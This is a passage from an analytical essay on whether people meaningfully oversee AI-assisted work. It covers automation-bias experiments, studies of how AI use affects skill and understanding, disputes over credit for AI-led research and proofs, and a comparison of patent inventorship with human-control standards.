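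Workers who liked AI let more errors through than sceptics did, although the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. Seeing three wrong figures in a row at the start made no difference to how people treated the rest, which is surprising if trust depends on experience, though three examples may be too few to change it. People spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong, although slower workers did somewhat better after the researchers controlled for other factors.

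Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The participant then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

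In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. These rates are adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task. Kahn and colleagues also report 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right.

Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so each of these switches turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rates understate how persuasive the advice was, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong, who agreed with the AI and had nothing to switch. In the practice rounds, the public scored 52%, about what guessing would give, and the cadets scored 77%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, then among people who started with the right answer, wrong advice changed the minds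 of roughly 35% of the public and 11% of the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in many ways. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1% of rounds) as for an AI (6.5%), so they were not especially wary of machines. Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary willingness to take advice.

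### Doctors with faulty advice

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

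The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is the difference between their results with wrong advice and with right advice. Right advice presumably helped some of them give correct ratings they would have missed alone, so the gap does not mean that the AI made them 60 points worse.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing comparison for a different task. Nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when reading alone, but only 23% with the AI. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each level seems to have had only three readers, so one expert who resisted the AI's suggestions could account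 for much of the last result.

Fewer studies have examined omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes an experiment in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This supports the attention explanation, because radiologists who trusted the AI over their own eyes might have looked just as long and then dismissed what they saw.

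*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025, with recommendations from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Across all six cases, these doctors put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors whose recommendations contained no planted errors.

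The errors affected only half of the cases, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice the overall figure. If the misled doctors did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they got about 62% right on the three with faulty advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those correct answers may have come from doctors who never read the bad advice. This trial had no group without AI either.

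The table puts these results on roughly the same scale. The figures for the chatbot trial are based on the estimate above, and the brain scan figures count any suspicion of an aneurysm as an error.

| People and task | Errors after wrong advice | Errors in the comparison | What the comparison was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, emissions figures | 18% to 69%, by type of error | None | None |
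| Cadets, aircraft | 8% switched to a wrong answer | None needed | Their own first answer |
| Public, aircraft | 18% switched to a wrong answer | None needed | Their own first answer |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 80% | 20% | Right advice |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 55% | 18% | Right advice |
| Inexperienced readers, brain scans | 77% | 37% | Same readers without AI |
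| Very experienced readers, brain scans | 37% | 37% | Same readers without AI |
| Doctors trained in AI, written cases | About 38% | About 10% | Other doctors with sound advice |

Only the aircraft and brain scan experiments show how much the wrong advice changed what people would otherwise have done. They are also the only ones in which some participants resisted the advice almost completely.

### Good results from poor checking

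People who accept many of a machine's errors can still do better with the machine than without it. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026), radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, although that difference could be due to chance. Interim results showed that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

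The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme. It does not show how often the radiologists followed a wrong suggestion, and they could have done so quite often. Suppose a radiologist working alone reads 800 out of 1,000 scans correctly, while an AI reads 950 correctly. If she copies the AI every time, she accepts all 50 of its errors but gets 150 more readings right than she would alone. Her patients are better off, but she has contributed nothing. If she instead catches 20 of the 50 errors without overruling any correct readings, she contributes 20 correct readings and raises the total to 970.

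A hospital that only wants accurate readings might be content with the radiologist who copies the machine's answers. But if the law requires a person to make the decision, copying should not meet that requirement, even though her results are good. The acceptance rate therefore still matters for judging human contribution after a trial has shown that the combination of person and machine works.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. People improved the result when they were better at the task than the AI and made it worse when the AI was better, presumably because someone who is worse than the AI will often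 be wrong when she overrules it. Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so people probably make the result worse more often now.

People can also trust a machine too little, rejecting its advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it performs better than they do. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

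Doctors may have made poor use of good advice in another trial. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of their 50 doctors access to GPT-4, a language model. Those doctors scored 76%, and the doctors with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors with access to GPT-4 missed most of that benefit, although some of them may not have known how to ask it for help.

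Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust much more common than automation bias. That figure seems too high. Their 702 members of the public played five easier rounds each, and four of every nine rounds should have come with AI advice, so about 1,560 of these easier rounds should have had it. Kahn and colleagues counted 1,592, so they must have included nearly every round with AI advice, even when the AI agreed with the participant. They would then count a participant as averse to algorithms even if she answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept her answer.

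### Why the results differ

How often people accept wrong answers probably depends a good deal on how hard the answers are to check. Anyone can compare two digits, but the online workers had to understand the reporting rules to judge whether a figure followed them. An engineer reviewing an agent's bridge calculations would likewise notice a misplaced decimal point more easily than a formula that does not apply to the site. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes an AI assistant that improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases, where a human check would be most valuable.

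Experts are usually less likely to accept a machine's wrong answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the other studies paid online workers to make judgements they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no incentive to check the machine's answers.

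This is partly right, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment and the doctors in Pakistan were working in their own field, and wrong advice still misled many of them. A bonus for accuracy did not help the online workers either, although it was only 75 pence and went only to the most accurate tenth.

Dratsch told the radiology society RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. None of these experiments tested that on doctors, and participants' mistakes could not harm a patient. Doctors might be more careful with a real patient. They might also follow the machine more often, if they expect a mistake to be easier to defend when the machine made it too.

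The experiments also contain far more errors than most people would tolerate in a product. The supposed AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, three of six written cases and four of seven emissions tables. Frequent errors should make people suspicious. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Naito cites evidence that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them. These experiments may therefore understate how likely a reviewer at work is to miss any one error, though they probably overstate the total harm, since a good system makes fewer errors.

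### Which remedies work

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer, so that it cannot become their starting point. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted this kind of anchoring. However, members of the public in the aircraft experiment decided first, and wrong advice still changed many of their answers.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with an AI's output. They gave several reasons for changing a rating, in fairly equal proportions, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. Recording a person's first answer can show that she changed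 her mind, but not whether she looked at the scan again.

Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch wrong answers. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted more advice when the AI explained it, but were no more accurate. This is probably because an AI system can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Daish and colleagues had more success with a different kind of explanation, a display showing how biased the AI was with respect to ethnicity. Most explanations give reasons to accept the AI's advice, whereas this one showed people a weakness in the AI. The 48 participants decided whether to grant parole, and their decisions were fairer with the display than when they decided alone.

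General warnings that a system makes mistakes are not much use, because they don't tell people which answers to check. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after they were told that the system was unreliable.

Warnings about particular answers worked better in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 doctors trained in AI work through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other doctors, although the true benefit could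 plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The scores came from three other language models, so the method depends on those models detecting the error. They may well detect one that a researcher inserted on purpose. But if ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, similar models may make the same one and show a green light, which would give the doctor even less reason to check. The trial also changes what the doctor contributes, because if she looks closely only at the red cases, the models' scores determine where she uses her judgement.

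Another approach is to have the machine withhold some of its predictions, ideally the ones most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test of this on clinicians, who first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be the kind of omission error Skitka and her colleagues saw in 1999.

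The evidence on training is mixed. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they resisted wrong advice well. The Pakistani doctors had spent 20 hours learning to use and question language models, but many still made mistakes. All of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. The cadets also had an easier task, because they could check the AI's answer against a simple guide to wings and tails. To recognise ChatGPT's mistakes, doctors need medical knowledge as well as training in AI.

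### What a short experiment cannot show

The online workers checked ten tables, and the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes. Someone who reviews AI output for a living may do it every day for years. Boredom and deadlines could make her less careful than these participants were. She could also get better at catching mistakes as she learns which kinds her system makes.

Long use of AI may also change how well a person works alone. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after its introduction. If that is typical, comparisons with unaided work become harder to interpret over time, since the AI would appear to help more each year partly because doctors' unaided performance was declining.

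Bengio and colleagues also mention proposals for "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. Drills repeated over several years could show whether people become more careful or less. They would have to include realistic wrong answers, and a hospital would need to make very sure it removed every one before it reached a patient.

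## Do people who work with AI direct and understand the result?

A radiologist who follows a bad AI suggestion has at least looked at the scan herself, but someone who has an AI assistant write a program or an essay can finish without having worked through any of it. Researchers have begun testing such people afterwards, without the assistant, to find out how much they understand.

### Programmers learning a new library

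Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior software developers. All used the programming language Python every week, but none knew Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

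The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI system. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, which published a summary of the trial, suggests that the developers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them.

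Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
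| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The two highest scorers wrote hardly any code. They worked almost exactly like the four who delegated everything, except that they questioned the assistant afterwards. They scored more than twice as high as those four, but an employer who saw only the finished programs could not have told the two groups apart. This suggests that people can understand work they did not carry out themselves. However, the evidence comes from only two people, who chose their own way of working and may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with.

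In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The trial doesn't prove this, because it covered one session with an unfamiliar library, Trio, and a quiz straight afterwards, and didn't measure lasting effects. A developer who already knew Trio might have checked the assistant's code well.

### Essays that their writers could not quote

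Goedecke compares the trial's design to a more famous MIT study. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed weaker connections between brain regions while they wrote.

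The weaker brain connections in the study may only mean that writing with ChatGPT takes less effort. Many people took the study as evidence that ChatGPT damages the brain, which goes far beyond what it found. Only 18 people took part in the final session, in which some who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and some who had written unaided used it. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

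Later papers can also make the evidence look larger than it is. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) cites Kosmyna's findings and then says that the MIT Media Lab validated them. Kosmyna's team was at the Media Lab, so the paper seems to count one study twice.

The quotation results are the most relevant here, and they don't depend on the brain recordings, but quoting tests memory more than understanding. A writer may be able to defend her argument without remembering a single sentence, and an actor can recite a speech he doesn't understand. If someone can't quote an essay minutes after finishing it, that is a reason to ask her questions about it, but it doesn't prove she couldn't answer them.

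### People who think they understand

Eleftheriou and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They had 85 students and recent graduates learn an academic concept and then solve a logic puzzle, each with one of four chatbots. One was a standard chatbot, one asked users to explain the idea in their own words, one showed them contrasting views and quizzed them, and one gave hints. Participants rated their own understanding and then answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

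Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their answers averaged 1.90 out of 3. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, their average rating was 91 and their average score was 63. People who had to explain the concept rated their understanding at 83 and scored 79 on the same scale. On the puzzle, people who got hints scored 45% higher than users of the standard chatbot and didn't find the work more demanding.

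The result for hints is the most reliable of these. The differences in grades on the concept could be due to chance, and putting a feeling and a grade on the same scale only lets us compare them roughly. Every participant had some kind of chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the standard chatbot was worse than a textbook.

Overconfidence also appeared in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. People who used ChatGPT on a 20-question test got about 13 right, roughly three more than an earlier group had without AI, but they thought they had got about 17 right. People overrate themselves on many tests without AI, so ChatGPT may not have caused the whole gap. Still, the gap means that even an honest person's claim to understand her AI-assisted work is fairly weak evidence that she does.

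People who trust AI more also report thinking less critically about its output, according to a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025). Some of this may be sensible, since a reliable tool needs less checking.

### Answers, hints and explanations

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the trials that tested people without AI after they had used it for a time. The results are mixed. In one trial, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with a standard version of GPT-4 did 48% better than a control group during practice, but 17% worse in an exam without it. Other students used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints and withhold solutions. They did 127% better than the control group during practice, and the researchers detected no loss in the exam.

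Another trial, with 211 participants, found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage when the researchers removed the assistant. In a group of trials with 1,222 participants, AI use lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

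These results fit the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's recordings. People seem to keep their understanding when they ask for explanations or hints, or attempt the work first, and to lose it when they ask for a finished answer. Only part of this evidence comes from random assignment. The mathematics trial assigned students to a kind of chatbot, but in most of the other studies people chose what to ask. Fan stresses that a chatbot's design doesn't determine who does the thinking. A student can click through hints without effort, or test every line of a complete solution.

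Asking people to reflect may not be enough either. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received only reflection questions were much less likely to revise their work than those who also received specific advice. Novices often did not know what to do with the questions.

Most of these participants were learners. As Fan points out, records of ordinary AI use come mostly from skilled workers and don't show what those workers could do alone. Learners and skilled workers may behave differently. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 coding sessions, the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. A senior engineer may delegate more than a beginner because she understands the task better and can specify it in one message, so the amount a person delegates is a poor guide to how well they understand the work.

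### Measuring who leads

A quiz can test whether people understand a result, but it is harder to measure who directed the project. The best-known attempt, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work.

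Models can rate far more work than people could read. But a model has only the written record, so it can miss ideas that came from a conversation or an earlier chat, as could a judge reading an inventor's chat log. A model from the same family as the AI used in the work may also overrate plans that resemble what it would have written.

The February figure is some evidence against a large bias toward Claude. If the raters had credited Claude with one in ten projects that people really led, the figure should have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. It was lower, so the raters can't have been that generous in February, provided Anthropic used the same method for both months. But human and machine work was probably easier to tell apart then. As Claude takes part in more of the research, more projects will be hard to classify, and a small bias in the raters will matter more.

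Anthropic could benefit from either a high or a low figure. A high one would help advertise its product and support its argument that frontier development needs to slow down, while a low one would reassure people who worry about losing control. The obvious remedy is to have outsiders rate a random sample of the projects and interview the people who worked on them. Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor these measures.

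An outside assessment has already shown how hard it is to publish such evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a different question from who leads it, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so people with full access might still have disagreed about what it showed.

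Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgement with that of its researchers at difficult points in real projects, asking what each would do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's result rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article describes this both as a test of whether Claude could pick a better step than the researcher and as the share of cases in which it matched the researcher's judgement. On the first description, a researcher who insisted on her own plan would usually have made the project worse, but on the second, the figure doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

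There is less evidence from outside the AI companies. In *Sharp Tools* (2025), Aayush Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft watched 19 developers use a coding agent on 33 real problems in software they had worked on before. The developers solved about half. Those who went step by step and revised the agent's output did better than those who handed over the whole problem at once. Microsoft also sells coding agents, but the researchers watched the developers directly instead of inferring their actions from logs. The agents were much weaker than today's, so steering may make less difference now.

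Webull reports that, in research involving Anthropic and a team at Stanford, people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations with Claude and usually adapted its answers instead of copying them. The researchers also found that users varied in how much they understood. Setting the direction takes little effort, since typing "design a footbridge" is enough. A better measure would record whether the person changed course after seeing the first results, and why. Cao argues that a creator's reasons often form during the work, so counting who gave the first instruction would miss when the creator began to direct the work.

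### Who found the enzymes?

Also in September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

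According to the New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic denied that Claude was trained on users' transcripts or that its biology team could access them. Two groups searching the same kind of data could also find the same thing independently, as often happens in science.

The agents worked for nearly 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, so people can't have supervised much of it closely. But they could have directed it with a single page of instructions. If a biologist told the agents which family of genes to look for and what should lie next to them in the DNA, she supplied a large part of the idea and the agents carried out a search. If she asked for anything unusual and let the agents decide what that meant, the system deserves much more of the credit.

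The instructions would therefore be the most useful evidence, along with those from any earlier failed searches. It would also matter who picked this system out of the results. A biologist who recognised it among 500 dull candidates would have contributed more than one who read a summary that put the discovery first. Anthropic could repeat the search several times without the most specific instructions. If the agents kept finding the enzymes, the human guidance was probably not essential. If they never did, Mestre's suspicion would be much more plausible.

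To check whether the Copenhagen work had reached the model, an independent auditor would need to look for it in Claude's training data and the agents' instructions, and compare the dates. Repeating the search would not show this. The usual incentive, as for a patent applicant, is to exaggerate what people contributed, but in this dispute a company that sells AI can gain by playing it down.

### Who signs a proof?

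Mathematicians disagree about credit even when they agree on who did what. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

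Naming Claude as the author shows readers where the proof came from, which helps them judge what the model can do. But Claude can't be held to account for an error in the way a professor can. A company's signature identifies who is answerable, since the company can correct or withdraw the paper, but it doesn't identify anyone who can explain the argument. A human author is supposed to have produced the proof, answer for its errors and be able to explain it, but may have done very little.

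Better records could settle whether a particular mathematician deserves credit by showing whether she suggested the strategy or only forwarded the problem. A seminar would provide further evidence, because other mathematicians could ask her why the argument fails without one of its assumptions. Neither would settle whether a model should ever be an author, because a signatory of the declaration could accept that Claude had every idea in a proof and still think authorship should go only to someone who can take responsibility.

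The declaration is easiest to apply when a person contributed something substantial. If nobody did, reserving credit for humans should leave the paper with no author, just as the first toy car transaxle had no inventor. In practice, people will be tempted to find somebody to sign. But a paper that openly has no human author would be more informative to readers than one whose human author can't explain it.

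### When a machine can check the result

Arguably, none of this matters much for a proof that a computer has checked. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. They prove that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a proof checker.

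Lean checks each step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, whether or not any human has understood the argument. Readers used to rely on an author's understanding partly because it was the best protection against mistakes. Lean's checking protects them better, and it stays just as reliable through a long proof.

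This argument is strong, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. If somebody defined "polynomial" wrongly in the Lean file, the proof could be flawless and still not settle the conjecture. Someone who understands the subject has to read the definitions, which is far less work than reading the proof but takes more than seeing that Lean accepted it.

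The main reply is that correctness was never the whole purpose of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians can learn that a statement is true from a proof nobody understands, but they can't yet see which neighbouring problems the same method would solve, or teach the method to a student.

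Both sides seem right about different uses of a proof. An engineer who needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on Lean's check, while a mathematician who wants to build on the method has to study it. That study can happen later, and someone other than the person who ran the AI system can do it. The check also provides no evidence about who deserves credit, since Lean would accept the same file whether the person submitting it had spent ten years on the problem or only pressed a key.

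Few other kinds of work come with a complete definition of success. A program could verify that the footbridge engineer's deck will bear the loads she listed, but not that she listed the right ones. London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened in 2000 because it swayed sideways as crowds walked across it, which British bridge standards did not cover at the time. A program that checked the design against those standards would have passed it. To notice the omission, someone would have had to understand how people walk on a moving deck.

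## Do inventorship criteria measure control and oversight?

Criteria for identifying inventors may be poor at showing whether a person controlled or oversaw AI-assisted work. For example, an engineer who notices that a bridge standard ignores the way people walk has overseen the design well. But she may not have invented anything, since the remedy could be a damper that any supplier sells. A court would then fairly give her no patent.

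### What the standards share

Patent law, copyright and the theory of meaningful human control all give little weight to merely stating a goal. Cao imagines a user who asks an image generator for a cat in boots and gets one, but the system's defaults determine nearly everything about the picture. A scientist who asks an AI system for a drug against AIDS is in much the same position, and so is a commander who tells a weapon to defend the ship and leaves it to work out what counts as a threat.

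Owning or supervising an AI system does not make someone an inventor either. *Patentability Risks Posed by AI in Drug Discovery* (2024), a guide from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned companies not to expect patents on molecules just because they own the AI platform that created them. The patent office has since withdrawn the guidance the firm was describing, but an owner who conceived nothing still wouldn't qualify. Similarly, a reviewer with the authority to reject an AI system's decisions does not satisfy data protection law if she never assesses them.

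The standards also seem to agree that understanding is necessary. An inventor has to be able to describe her invention in detail. The tracing condition of meaningful human control requires somebody to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a person supervising an automated car would fail this condition if she didn't know the traffic rules.

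This resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the two standards require people to understand different things. A chemist can know a compound's structure and how to make it, as conception requires, without knowing what it does to the liver. That gap in her knowledge would not prevent her from patenting the compound, but it would be a serious problem if she were responsible for controlling its use.

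### Conception ends, but oversight continues

An inventor can finish her part in an afternoon by forming the complete idea, and she is still the inventor if she leaves the company the next day.

In *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025), the Federal Circuit's ruling on CRISPR, the nearest thing to a continuing duty is reasonable diligence. This means only that an inventor kept working towards a functioning version. It doesn't require her to monitor what the invention does afterwards.

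Past attention matters much less for oversight than for inventorship. A toxicologist who approves a drug trial in March has to review it again in June if an AI agent proposes doubling the dose. People can exercise control in advance by deciding where and how a system may operate, but someone must still notice when those conditions no longer hold.

### A good reviewer may add nothing new

Inventing and reviewing can be very different. The government scientists who tested AZT did most of what one could want from a reviewer, but they were not inventors of the five main patents. Their assessment was highly skilled and independent. They knew the samples only by code names, and the drug company's scientist suggested starting concentrations but, according to the Federal Circuit, "hardly controlled the conduct of the testing". Their assessment could also have changed what happened next, since the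 company would presumably have had to reconsider the drug if the result had been negative.

The code names made the test more independent and the testers better reviewers, because they couldn't favour a compound they didn't recognise. But the code names also weakened the testers' case for inventorship, since someone who doesn't know which compound she is testing can hardly have conceived its use.

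Recognising that something is good doesn't make someone its inventor, even when it takes skill. Under the USPTO's current guidance, the inventor of a new plant must have contributed to creating it, as well as recognising that it was unique and propagating it. Someone who finds a remarkable wild oak and grows copies therefore doesn't qualify. A reviewer's whole job, by contrast, may be to recognise whether work is good, and if it is sound, she should leave it alone.

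The third Pannu factor causes a related problem because it excludes people who only explain well-known concepts or the state of the art, and a safety reviewer mostly applies well-known concepts. She knows which chemical groups tend to damage the liver, which heart tests a new drug needs and how large a safety margin is normal. A hospital would probably prefer a reviewer who applied this knowledge reliably to one who had an original theory of toxicity.

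### Reasons and results

An inventor's reasons for choosing an approach are irrelevant to conception. In the AZT case, the judges relied on an earlier decision that a man's "reasons or lack of reasons" for including a particular compound in his method didn't matter, because he had thought of the method in definite terms. The tracking condition is nearly the opposite, since it requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Someone who picked a compound by rolling dice could have conceived its use as a drug, but her medical judgement wouldn't have controlled the choice.

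An inventor also doesn't have to know that her idea works. The Federal Circuit discussed a partial exception in the CRISPR ruling. When a claim includes the result of a biological process, patent law expects the inventor to have some basis for predicting that result. A scientist named Hitzeman had claimed such a result, with yeast making a viral protein and assembling it into particles. Nobody had achieved this in yeast, and he only hoped it would happen, so his conception was incomplete. But even a well-founded prediction that a drug will work is much less than an overseer needs, because she also has to consider how it might fail and whom it might hurt.

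### One good idea and one bad omission

A person can become a joint inventor by contributing a single idea, even if she didn't contribute to every claim. Gaps matter more in oversight. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions while designing a drug trial, and each has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous mistake. If nobody checks them, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 33%. If a reviewer checks 20 of them perfectly, the chance is still about 18%. Patients would therefore face more than half of the original risk even though the reviewer had covered half of the decisions, which would be a very large share for a joint inventor.

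This comparison treats all the decisions as equally dangerous, which they rarely are. A sensible reviewer would check the dose first and the formatting of the consent form last. Even so, her worst lapse may matter more than everything she did well, whereas an inventor can rely on her best contribution.

Inventors and overseers also have different incentives. A would-be inventor normally gains by claiming a larger role, so courts want evidence beyond her own word. An overseer's interests can change when something goes wrong. Beforehand, she and her employer both want to show that she reviewed the work carefully. After a patient is harmed, she may say she had 20 minutes for the review and no access to the data, while her employer insists the decision was hers.

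Cao cites work by Porsdam Mann and colleagues on a "credit–blame asymmetry", in which people who use AI are readily blamed for harmful results but find it hard to claim full credit for good ones. If that is right, the same chemist could have reason to exaggerate her contribution when applying for a patent and to minimise it at a later inquiry. Rules of evidence that guard only against exaggeration would be of little help at the inquiry.

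### Cao's four conditions

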